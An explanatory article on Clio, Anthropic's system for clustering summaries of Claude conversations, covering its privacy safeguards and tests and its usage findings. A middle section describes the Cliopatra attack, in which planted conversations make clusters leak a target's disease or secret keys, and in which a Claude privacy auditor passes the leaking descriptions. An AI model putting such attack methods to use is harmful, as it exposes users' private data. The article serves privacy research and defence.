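# Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude

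## How Clio turns conversations into descriptions of use

Clio is a system that Anthropic built to study what people do with its Claude AI models. It takes a large sample of conversations, has Claude summarize each one, groups similar summaries and shows analysts a short description of each group instead of the conversations. The name is short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic announced the system in *Clio* (2024) on December 12 of that year and released a technical paper with it. The announcement compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. Alex Tamkin led the project, and Miles McCain built the large-scale version that the paper describes. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, the name it uses in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

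Companies that run AI assistants have records of what people use them for, but they had published little from those records. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) gives four reasons. Users share personal and business secrets in these conversations, so studying them risks violating users' privacy. Reading transcripts is repetitive, and some of the content would distress reviewers. Competitors can learn about a company's customers from its usage figures. And no team could read more than a small fraction of the millions of messages that users send each day.

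Software that reads and summarizes conversations can handle their volume and spare reviewers from reading them, and it may help with privacy if the summaries leave out enough personal detail. It doesn't remove the risk that competitors will benefit from published findings. Anthropic still published a list of Claude's most common uses, even though Tamkin and colleagues thought the release could hurt the company commercially.

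Tamkin and colleagues also had a safety reason for drawing Clio's categories from the conversations themselves. Tests before a model's release cover only the problems that the testers thought of. With Clio, an analyst can find uses that nobody had planned to look for.

### From a sample to summaries

A Clio run starts with a sample of conversations. For its published research, Anthropic samples from the consumer plans of Claude.ai and leaves out business customers. It can pick conversations at random, so that each has the same chance of being chosen, or it can pick Claude's replies at random and keep the conversations they belong to, removing duplicates. With the second method, a conversation with twenty replies is roughly twenty times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one. Tamkin and colleagues picked conversations directly for their study of general use, which covered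 a million of them, and picked replies for a comparison of languages.

An analyst who wants to study only part of the traffic can filter the sample first. A text-matching rule is enough for simple cases. For harder ones, Claude answers a yes-or-no question about every conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

The next step is facet extraction. A facet is a question that Clio answers about every conversation in the sample. Some facets need no AI, such as the number of turns, which a short program can count. Others, such as the language of the conversation or a rating from 1 to 5 of how concerning it is, have a limited set of answers. Clio relies most on the open-ended facets, and the main one is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"

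In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered these questions. Anthropic instructed it to reply in English, in at most two sentences, and to assume neither good nor bad faith. It also had to leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and proper nouns of any kind. Because every summary is in English, requests for the same thing in Japanese and in Spanish can end up in the same group.

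Tamkin and colleagues demonstrate the process on WildChat, a public dataset of about one million chatbot conversations, which let them print users' actual messages. One user asked, "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". Clio summarized this as a request for code or guidance on reducing graphics processor (GPU) use while fine-tuning (further training) a large language model.

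Nothing in that message needed removing. Other examples show that the instruction to omit proper nouns does not always work, evidently because it is a request to a model rather than a filter. Three of the six WildChat summaries in the paper still contain a proper noun (Minecraft, England, and a game called Jailbreak), though none of these identifies anybody.

### Grouping the summaries

To group the summaries by meaning, Clio first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar texts get similar lists, so the distance between two lists shows how similar the texts are. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made this practical for sentences. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with BERT, an earlier language model that had to process the sentences two at a time. Sentence-BERT took about five seconds because it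 processes each sentence once and then compares the embeddings. In 2024, Clio used a free model based on that work, all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768 numbers for each summary.

Clio then sorts the points into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centers among the points, assigns every point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It is looking for the grouping that makes the following sum as small as possible:

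Σᵢ Σₓ ‖x − μᵢ‖²

The outer sum runs over the k clusters and the inner one over the embeddings x in cluster i, whose center, μᵢ, is the average of those embeddings. K-means minimizes the total squared distance between the embedded summaries and their clusters' centers. It reliably converges, but not always to the smallest possible total, and different starting centers can produce different clusters.

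Tamkin and colleagues tried other algorithms and were somewhat surprised at how well k-means did. Their explanation is that conversations vary continuously rather than falling into well-separated types, and k-means is good at dividing a continuous spread into neighborhoods. The borders between clusters are therefore partly arbitrary. Every conversation also goes into exactly one cluster, however many subjects it covers. Anthropic estimates in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics.

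Anthropic does not publish its values of k, which can reach many thousands. Someone running a network of abusive accounts could use them to work out how much activity would be too little to form its own cluster.

### Naming the clusters and building the hierarchy

A cluster is at first only a set of nearby points. To name it, Clio gives a larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 2024) a random sample of 50 summaries from the cluster, along with the 50 summaries from other clusters that lie closest to its center. The model then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that fit the first set but not the second. Without the outside examples, several neighboring clusters of programming questions might all get a name like "Help with code".

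Other researchers had already built systems that cluster text and have a language model describe the clusters. Tamkin and colleagues credit software from the company Nomic and a system called LLooM. Lam, Teoh and colleagues built LLooM because older tools for finding topics in text mostly return keywords (*Concept Induction*, 2024). For a set of toxic comments, one such tool returned "women, power, female", while LLooM returned "Criticism of traditional gender roles".

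Lam and colleagues also warned that distances between embeddings tend to reflect surface wording more than meaning. Clio probably reduces this problem by embedding short summaries in a uniform style instead of the raw text. LLooM, unlike Clio, writes an explicit criterion for each concept and then has a model score every text against it. Clio groups conversations whose summaries have similar embeddings, and no model then checks whether the finished cluster description fits each conversation.

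A large run can produce thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in levels. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and uses k-means again to group them into neighborhoods of about 40, because the full list might be too long for Claude to read at once. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, then merges duplicates across neighborhoods, assigns every cluster to the category that fits it best, and renames each category based on the clusters assigned to it. Clio shuffles the list of categories during assignment so that Claude doesn't favor those listed first. It repeats these steps until the top level has few enough categories.

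A formula sets the target size of each level. If B is the number of base clusters, T the number of top clusters and L the number of levels, then each level should have

r = (T / B)^(1 / (L − 1))

times as many clusters as the level below it. Take 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels. Then r is the square root of 10/1,000, which is 0.1, and the middle level should have 100 clusters. With four levels r would be about 0.215, and the sizes would run 1,000, 215, 46 and 10. These are targets only. The prompts let Claude go as low as half the number or as high as one and a half times, so a middle level of 50 or 150 would also pass.

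Clio put the WildChat question about graphics processors in a base cluster named "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation". That cluster was part of "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", which was part of the top-level cluster "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The base name is informative, but the top-level name is too broad to give an analyst much idea of what the user asked. The same top-level cluster also included a user's question about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". A chart of Clio's broadest categories can therefore group very different conversations under one name.

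### The four safeguards

Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group such as a village of 100 people, or a particular organization such as a business with 15 employees. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, four safeguards are meant to keep this information from analysts.

1. The prompt for the summaries tells Claude to omit private details, as described above.
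2. Clio drops any cluster that falls below a minimum size. The minimum applies to separate accounts as well as to conversations, so one person who raises the same subject 500 times does not create a visible cluster.
3. When Claude describes a cluster, it again has instructions to leave out private information. Tamkin and colleagues state this in their account of the design, although the naming prompt they print has no such sentence. It may be in the part that changes with each facet, which they mostly omit.
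4. A privacy auditor, which is a Claude model with its own prompt, reads the name and description of each remaining cluster, and Clio removes those that reveal too much.

The auditor rates text from 1, for text that could identify an individual or a very small group, to 5, for text that identifies nobody. A score of 3 is for details that narrow things down to a few thousand people, and Tamkin and colleagues treat 3 and above as acceptable. The scale measures how identifiable people are, so a cluster about something extremely sensitive can still pass. In the examples in the auditor's prompt, a request for help with a job application to a seafood restaurant in a named small town gets a 2, and a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5 because nothing in it identifies the user.

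Clio's privacy protections don't provide a mathematical guarantee. Methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change a published result, provide one for other kinds of data. Tamkin and colleagues found such methods hard to apply to free-flowing text and relied on several imperfect layers of protection, so the evidence for Clio's privacy has to come from tests.

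The four layers are also not fully independent. In three of them, Claude follows a prompt, and the fourth, the minimum size, is a plain count. If Claude fails to recognize some kind of identifying detail in a summary, it may well miss the same detail in the cluster description and again in the audit. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures could be correlated in this way.

All four safeguards apply to Clio's use in research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company runs a different version for safety work, in which a small number of authorized staff can trace results to accounts.

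### What an analyst sees, and what a run costs

Researchers can view the clusters as a map or a tree. The map reduces the 768 dimensions to two and places similar clusters near each other. The tree expands from broad categories into narrower ones. Selecting a cluster shows its description and a breakdown by the other facets, such as how many of its conversations are in Spanish or how its share has changed over time. Another feature opens individual example conversations, but only for public or synthetic data, or for staff with an authorized need.

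The outside researchers whom Anthropic let use the system in 2026 received only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded facet can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that the error is hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Of that, $45.00 goes to facet extraction, the only step in which a model reads every conversation in full. Naming the clusters costs $3.75, and building the hierarchy costs $0.06.

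They call the estimate rough, and it looks low in places. They assume 1,000 clusters, summaries of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and about 1,000 tokens of input for naming each cluster. But the naming step uses 100 summaries per cluster, or about 10,000 tokens. Correcting for that brings the total to around $76. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the privacy auditor. Still, even twice the published figure would be far less than the wages of people reading 100,000 transcripts.

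The models and prices here date from 2024, when Anthropic said it planned to move Clio to newer Claude models as they came out. According to Anthropic's appendix of August 2026, the system still embeds Claude's summaries and clusters them with k-means, using prompts substantially the same as the published ones. However, Anthropic now merges some clusters that fall short of the minimum size. This keeps their conversations in the results, but means that a single cluster may combine unrelated activities. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies.

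## Tests of whether Clio protects privacy

Clio meets neither k-anonymity nor differential privacy, two formal standards that researchers often rely on when they publish data about people. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record in it matches at least k − 1 others on all the details that could identify someone, such as age, sex and postcode. If k is 50, a neighbor who knows those details can narrow the search to no fewer than 50 records. Clio's minimum cluster size works on a similar idea, and *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Clio's protection as loosely based on k-anonymity. The match is loose because Clio produces prose rather than a table, so the description of a cluster of 50 people could still include a detail that only one of them mentioned.

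Differential privacy has an exact definition. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record and any set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 the probability can rise by about 11%, and with ε = 5 it can rise 148-fold. Procedures usually meet this standard by adding random noise to counts.

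Neither standard fits Clio's prose easily, so Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information got through instead.

### Anthropic's own test

Anthropic ran the privacy auditor, the Claude model that scores text from 1 to 5, on raw conversations, on their summaries and on the cluster descriptions. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which means the text could identify a person, a small group or a particular organization. About 1.5% of the summaries scored that low. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored 3 or below.

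These figures depend on the auditor's accuracy, which Tamkin and colleagues also tested. They took 607 harmless descriptions from real clusters and made 630 harmful ones by inserting fictional private details, such as names and addresses. The auditor classified 98% of the 1,237 correctly, which leaves about 25 errors. They don't report how many were missed leaks and how many were false alarms.

The auditor is also the last of Clio's four safeguards, so if it can't recognize some kind of leak, it will let that leak through and then fail to count it. The 98% result doesn't rule this out, because the test set contains only the kinds of leak that its makers thought to insert.

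Finding no leaks in a sample also doesn't show that the rate is zero, and it is unclear how large the sample was. The paper's text gives 5,000 conversations, but a table of its runs lists 25,000 for the privacy test. Tamkin and colleagues may have drawn 25,000 and scored 5,000 of them, but they don't explain the difference or give the number of clusters. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, the smaller sample would make 50 clusters and the larger 250. At 95% confidence, finding no leaks in 50 clusters is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and finding none in 250 with a rate of up to about 1.2%. In a run with 3,000 clusters, a rate of 1% would mean 30 leaks.

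Tamkin and colleagues fairly described private information as falling to "undetectable levels" in their evaluations. Anthropic says on its help page that its testing validated that Clio's research outputs "contain no identifiable private information", which is a stronger claim than the 2024 test can support.

### Identifying details and sensitive subjects

The auditor scores only how identifiable people are, so a cluster about severe suicidal thoughts can get a 5. This is reasonable as long as nobody can work out who is in a cluster. If somebody can, the score doesn't measure how much harm would follow.

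A finding can also harm people without identifying any of them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call a violation of group privacy. For example, a cluster might show that speakers of one minority language often ask how to avoid immigration checks. It would name nobody and could pass all four safeguards, but officials might treat every speaker of the language with suspicion. Tamkin and colleagues say their evaluations suggest that such violations are unlikely. However, the auditor doesn't score for group privacy violations, so its results are weak evidence that they are unlikely.

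Anthropic dealt with some of this in the privacy threat model that it published in August 2026, a document that sets out which attacks its released data should withstand. It lists four harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small group, such as one local congregation
- linking an organization to a non-public activity

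Patterns in large populations don't count as privacy harms, because the research is meant to find them. Anthropic leaves wider concerns about groups to the review of each study's design. Unlike the auditor's scale, the threat model takes sensitivity into account, so narrowing a cluster to twenty real people is a greater concern if they wanted advice on ending a relationship than if they liked swimming.

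### An attack with planted conversations

In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) describe what they call the first privacy attack on systems like Clio. They released the paper in March, and it is due to appear at NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference. Peter Kairouz, who works at Google, also co-wrote *Urania*, which presents a competing system.

The researchers attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, and the only real users' data at stake was already public in WildChat. In the main experiment, they added one target conversation at a time to 1,000 WildChat conversations. The 100 targets were synthetic medical questions, each written by Claude for an invented person with a given age, sex, set of symptoms and disease. The attacker knew the person's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to identify their disease from a list of possible ones. The attack relies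 on planting conversations in the sample, so that a cluster can pass the minimum size without really hiding the target.

The success rate depended heavily on which models ran the system. The success rate of up to 65% in the paper's abstract matches a version that used the Qwen models. The attack did less well with Claude, which Anthropic uses to run Clio. Simple text matching on the cluster descriptions gave the right disease for 34 of the 100 targets, and having a Claude model read the descriptions raised this to 39. As a baseline, Claude guessed from the known facts without Clio's output and got 22 right.

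The gap between 22 and 39 understates the problem, because the attacker can often tell a real leak from a guess. When Annamalai and colleagues let the text-matching attack abstain, it gave no answer for 83% of the targets in the Claude version. Its 17 remaining answers were all correct, whereas guessing would have got about 4 of them right.

The first safeguard had already failed for many of these targets. Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic used for summaries in 2024, left the disease in 49% of their summaries, the person's sex in 53% and their age in 22%. The examples of private details in its prompt don't include age or illness. Annamalai and colleagues argue that Tamkin and colleagues still claimed to protect privacy in a much broader sense than these examples suggest. I agree, because the definition in the 2024 paper covers anything that could identify an individual.

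They also tried the attack on 100 templated coding requests containing secret access keys, and recovered 56 of the keys. In the other 44 cases, the summary had already left out the key. These requests stressed that the key must stay exactly as written, so they were easier targets than most.

Annamalai and colleagues left the auditor out of these runs and tested it separately. They gave it 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack had confidently extracted a disease, using Claude and three other model families. The auditor should have rejected all of them, but it rejected none and gave 57.7% the top score. Its written justifications were that the descriptions contained no names or places, and that age, sex and common symptoms are general information. Each detail is general on its own, but someone who knows a man of a certain age with certain symptoms may recognize him from the combination.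 The auditor is given only the text, so it can't account for what a reader already knows. Anthropic's 2024 test used the same kind of auditor, so it could have missed leaks like these.

The attack gets much weaker in larger samples. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it gave a confident answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers in the largest sample were all correct, but they covered only two of 100 targets, and guessing from five symptoms was already right about 53% of the time. Published studies with Clio have used larger samples, such as about 250,000 conversations in each outside study of 2026 and more than four million in Anthropic's 2025 study of economic tasks, so the attack would presumably succeed less often in them. Annamalai and colleagues respond that privacy has to hold for every user, and that revealing a few people's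 information with certainty is a serious breach.

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who blogs as "Ted", pointed out in *Research highlight* that the 2024 paper's list of privacy risks left out planted data, although specialists have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to people who can add their own records. He also granted that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly and analyzed only a sample. The first reason no longer holds, because Anthropic published the cluster descriptions from three outside studies in August 2026.

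### The Imperial College audit and the dispute over it

Anthropic (2026) commissioned a privacy audit of those descriptions because it hopes to open the system to more researchers. The auditors came from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which has studied the limits of anonymization. Their task was to reidentify users or cause any of the other harms in the threat model. They had two weeks, the clusters Anthropic was about to publish, an earlier version of the threat model, and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more.

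According to Anthropic, the auditors could do neither. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation, since the link doesn't connect the project to any identifiable person or organization. Still, the company promised to make descriptions less likely to repeat such wording and to run the auditors' linking method on future releases itself. It also expects its planned increase in the minimum number of users to help.

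The audit is better evidence than the 2024 test in one respect: skilled people tried to identify users with outside information, whereas in the earlier test a model scored the text. But as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with the clusters they worked with. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit therefore doesn't rule out their attack. They had reported the attack to Anthropic earlier. The company acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and described possible defenses, including better filtering of sensitive content and restricted access to Clio.

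In the threat model, Anthropic says an outsider could plant conversations, but the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the sampling window only after a study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample, form a cluster and get past automated and human review.

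Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside access changes this, because a researcher who helps design a study knows the question in advance, and the researcher's acquaintances may too. Publishing the clusters also gives these people a reason to attack. Anthropic considers malicious researchers, but mainly those who might write a harmful question, which it expects to catch in review or in a trial run on WildChat. That doesn't cover a researcher who asks a harmless question and plants conversations separately. Annamalai and colleagues also point out that Anthropic itself has reported malicious actors sending Claude very large numbers of messages.

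Random sampling is Anthropic's strongest argument. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations at random from 100 million. Each conversation has a 0.25% chance of inclusion. An attacker can plant more conversations to get enough of them into the sample, but this doesn't make the target's conversation more likely to be included. If the attack worked on 2% of the targets that were included, it would succeed against about one target in 20,000.

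That figure is reassuring for a person who mentions an illness once, but someone who discusses it in 40 separate conversations would have about a 9.5% chance of at least one being sampled. The protection also depends on the size of Claude's traffic, so it would be weaker in a study of a narrow subject or a small product. I find Anthropic's case convincing for most users in studies like those it has run so far, but it rests on an estimate of what attackers would bother to do. It also relies on human review, which is untested. Annamalai and colleagues built a version of the attack whose results look harmless, and with Claude it gave confident answers about as often as the original, but they didn't try it on human reviewers.

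### What a formal guarantee costs

Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues built at Google, shows what Clio would gain and lose with differential privacy. Like Clio, it summarizes conversations, embeds the summaries and clusters them. It then differs in three ways:

1. It uses a version of k-means that adds noise when it calculates the cluster centers.
2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that fall below a threshold.
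3. For each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.

A model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without access to the conversations or their summaries, so the guarantee holds even if a model fails to remove private details. In Clio, the model that names a cluster reads the summaries directly.

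Urania's privacy protections make its results less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public dataset of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The ε totals below are the sums of the privacy budgets for each step.

| Total ε | Topic overlap with the Clio copy | AI judge preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|
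| No limit | 0.907 | not tested |
| 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 under the loosest limit to about 300 under the strictest. Even the strictest limit, ε = 5, allows the 148-fold change mentioned earlier, so its privacy guarantee is weak.

An AI judge still preferred Urania's summaries most of the time, but this probably isn't a good guide to their quality. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more sensitive to the loss of detail than the judge was. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, for example, the Clio copy filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", presumably because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. In a separate rating, the judge gave both systems low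 scores, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

The evidence that Urania leaks less is mixed. In a passive test, without planting conversations, Liu and colleagues used only the published summaries to try to detect whether one sensitive conversation was present among about 100. They scored slightly higher against the Clio copy (0.58) than against Urania (0.53), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The difference was much larger under the attack by Annamalai and colleagues. With Claude models, the attack's confident answers were right 100% of the time against Clio, 65% against Urania at ε = 50, and 48% at ε = 25. Privacy budgets that large give almost no formal guarantee, but the noise still helped because it sometimes put the wrong disease into a description.

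Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so the effective ε can be ten times as large for someone with ten conversations in the data.

More recent work makes the trade-off look less severe. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used Urania on 2.1 million real conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They still obtained roughly 800 clusters, and report a total ε of at most 0.04 for all their statistics, which means one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 4%.

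Sampling may explain part of the improvement. A standard result in differential privacy is that if each conversation enters the sample with probability q, and an attacker doesn't know which ones were drawn, the budget shrinks to

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With the hypothetical 0.25% chance from above, an ε of 5 falls to about 0.31. Anthropic's argument about sampling has the same basis, but Clio has no ε to put into the formula, so how much it benefits from sampling is a matter of judgment.

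Another Google system, SHIP, doesn't use clusters. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHIP* that cluster summaries are often too coarse for detailed statistics and don't show how attributes relate, such as which medical tests go with which symptoms. SHIP sorts conversations into categories and releases an artificial table with similar statistics, under differential privacy. On WildChat, its tables let an AI model answer factual questions about the data more accurately than the best earlier private method did, by an average of 12.7 percentage points. But SHIP starts from a list of the analyst's questions, so it is a poor replacement for Clio for finding uses that nobody thought to ask about.

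## What Clio found about how people use Claude

In a research run, analysts can't read the conversations, so they depend on Claude to summarize and sort them correctly. Tamkin and colleagues tested this by having reviewers at Anthropic compare samples of Clio's work with the real conversations, and by running Clio on invented conversations whose topics the team already knew.

### How accurately Clio sorts conversations

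Reviewers read 200 conversations alongside Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the conversations were a random sample, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half as possibly harmful. Accuracy was 93% in the random half, which matters more for studies of ordinary use. With only 100 conversations in that half, the true rate could be between about 86% and 97%. Most of the errors came from long conversations about several topics, where Claude's summary left out some of the user's requests, though usually not the harmful ones.

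The reviewers also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there, and many of the mistakes were small. For example, a cluster about business case studies might include a request to analyze a stock. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters of random conversations and 96% of the clusters of flagged ones.

For the second test, Tamkin and colleagues wrote a list of 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals then invented narrower subjects and opening messages, and Claude continued each conversation. This produced 19,476 conversations, split evenly among 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered them without seeing the list, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared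 with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

On a similar set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness about such material made both the sorting and the test conversations worse. Some of the 18 categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, also overlapped.

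Both of these tests were easier than a real run, in which Clio also has to invent the broad categories. Tamkin and colleagues tried that on the same conversations, but they judged the results by eye and gave no accuracy figure. Most of the categories were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", which is too mixed to be useful.

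The tests also mostly covered topics. The one exception was Claude's rating of how concerning a conversation is, which had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the reviewers' ratings across the 200 conversations, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Anthropic warned in 2026 that the original work had not validated facets about users' emotions or Claude's behavior, so the published accuracy figures don't apply to them. Several of the later studies depend on these facets.

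### What people used Claude for in October 2024

The first survey covered one million conversations from the Free and Pro plans between October 17 and 24, 2024. Web and mobile app development was the largest of Clio's broad categories, with over 10% of conversations. Writing, research and education each had between 6% and 10%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

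Within the broad categories, Clio found thousands of narrower ones. Tamkin and colleagues mention people who asked Claude to interpret their dreams, run tabletop role-playing games as the Dungeon Master, or improve traffic flow.

Anthropic compared languages using a separate sample of about 2.3 million conversations. Economic theory, elder care, and anime and manga came up more often in other languages than in English. Elder care was especially overrepresented in Japanese and Chinese.

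These results are ratios, so they are a poor measure of how common a subject is. Suppose 4% of all conversations are in Japanese, but 12% of those in a cluster about elder care are. Japanese is then three times as common in that cluster as in the whole sample. But if the cluster has 1,000 conversations, only 120 are in Japanese, which is about 0.13% of the roughly 91,000 Japanese conversations in the sample. Several clusters can also cover the same subject, and Tamkin and colleagues note that the others might have a different mix of languages.

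The language of a conversation is also a poor guide to the user's country. Clio didn't support analysis by geography in 2024, but now does. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) uses Clio to estimate that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics or social issues.

Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on two public datasets that researchers often use to study chatbots. The patterns of use were quite different from Claude's, so a researcher who had only this public data would have got a misleading picture of Claude's users. Many WildChat users wanted prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website for comparing language models, had more users testing what the models could or would do, and one of its large clusters was requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Coding was common in both datasets, at 15–25%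 of conversations.

Anthropic next used Clio to study work. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that the tool was used for the first Anthropic Economic Index, a study of AI in the economy that the company planned to update every six months. Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's societal impacts team, told Axios that the sample was around a million conversations from seven days. The figure of more than four million given earlier for this study presumably covers several samples. Ganguli said his team kept only the conversations about work, so the index's percentages are shares of work conversations and can't be compared directly with those from October 2024.

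### How outside researchers got access

Anthropic's own teams chose the questions for these studies. In February 2026, the company began a pilot in which three outside groups chose their own: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. It picked these groups because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with a rough first version.

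Each group proposed a study and wrote the facets for it. Anthropic's researchers helped with the technical side of the wording, and the groups tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic paid to run the final questions on its own servers, using conversations from April and May 2026.

Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR studied about 250,000 from Claude Code. METR's sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The sampling period spanned the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare use before and after.

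Staff then read every cluster description before the groups received it. Anthropic reports how much they removed or redacted from the open-ended clusters:

| Group | Subject of the study | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people divide work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

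Anthropic says it kept most descriptions of misuse and removed only those that explained how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. The affected clusters in the Stanford study were more than twice the average size, so counting clusters alone would understate how much was missing.

The Oxford figures omit one facet, which Anthropic removed completely because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. Staff noticed the problem without reading the conversations, presumably because the results looked odd. They would have been less likely to notice a bad question whose results looked plausible.

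The groups had about 60 days to analyze their data and share a first write-up. Anthropic could review the write-ups for privacy, confidential information, details that might help people break its rules, and accuracy. It asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of its method. The agreements let the groups publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic.

### Why clusters can mislead

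Anthropic's researchers spend weeks rewording a question and rerunning it, but the outside groups in the pilot couldn't do this with Claude data, because every new dataset needed another privacy review. They used WildChat as a substitute. Some questions that worked well on it gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, as one would expect from the differences Tamkin and colleagues had found between the two datasets.

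Anthropic therefore gave the groups written guidance on how to interpret their results, and published it with the data in August. One warning is about facets that force Claude to answer. The example is a question about the user's expected attitude toward running, based on any preferences the conversation reveals. Most conversations don't mention running, but Claude has to answer anyway. It might record that a user who wants book recommendations dislikes running, since reading suggests a preference for sitting still.

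This can badly distort a result. Suppose 2,000 of 250,000 conversations contain real evidence of whether the user likes running, and 1,500 of those users do. Claude then guesses that 70% of the users in the other 248,000 dislike it. The study would report that about 70% of users dislike running, even though 75% of those who gave any evidence like it. Adding a "not applicable" option would mostly solve this, as would first filtering the sample for conversations that mention running.

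The same thing happens with a facet for what Claude did wrong. Claude will find some fault, however minor, in every conversation, so the clusters will make problems look much more common than they are. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from facets like this.

Even with a well-worded facet, the descriptions can exaggerate harm. The prompts tell Claude to describe harmful behavior clearly and to slightly prefer names that do so. This is useful when looking for abuse, but in a study of ordinary use, Claude can label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A cluster's name also tends to reflect its most worrying conversations, so it can sound worse than the typical conversation in the cluster.

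The size of a cluster is uncertain too. One activity can split into several clusters if Claude words its summaries of it in different ways. A second run on the same data will also divide the conversations differently. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. The percentages from October 2024 came from open-ended clusters, so by that standard they are only rough. The order of the leading categories could partly reflect how Clio happened to divide the coding conversations.

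Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a November study of about 207,000 research sessions, used fixed categories. A model labeled each session from an existing list of scientific fields and research tasks instead of writing summaries to be clustered. In Claude's general-purpose apps, 33.7% of the research sessions were for data analysis and 32.0% were for writing and communication, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

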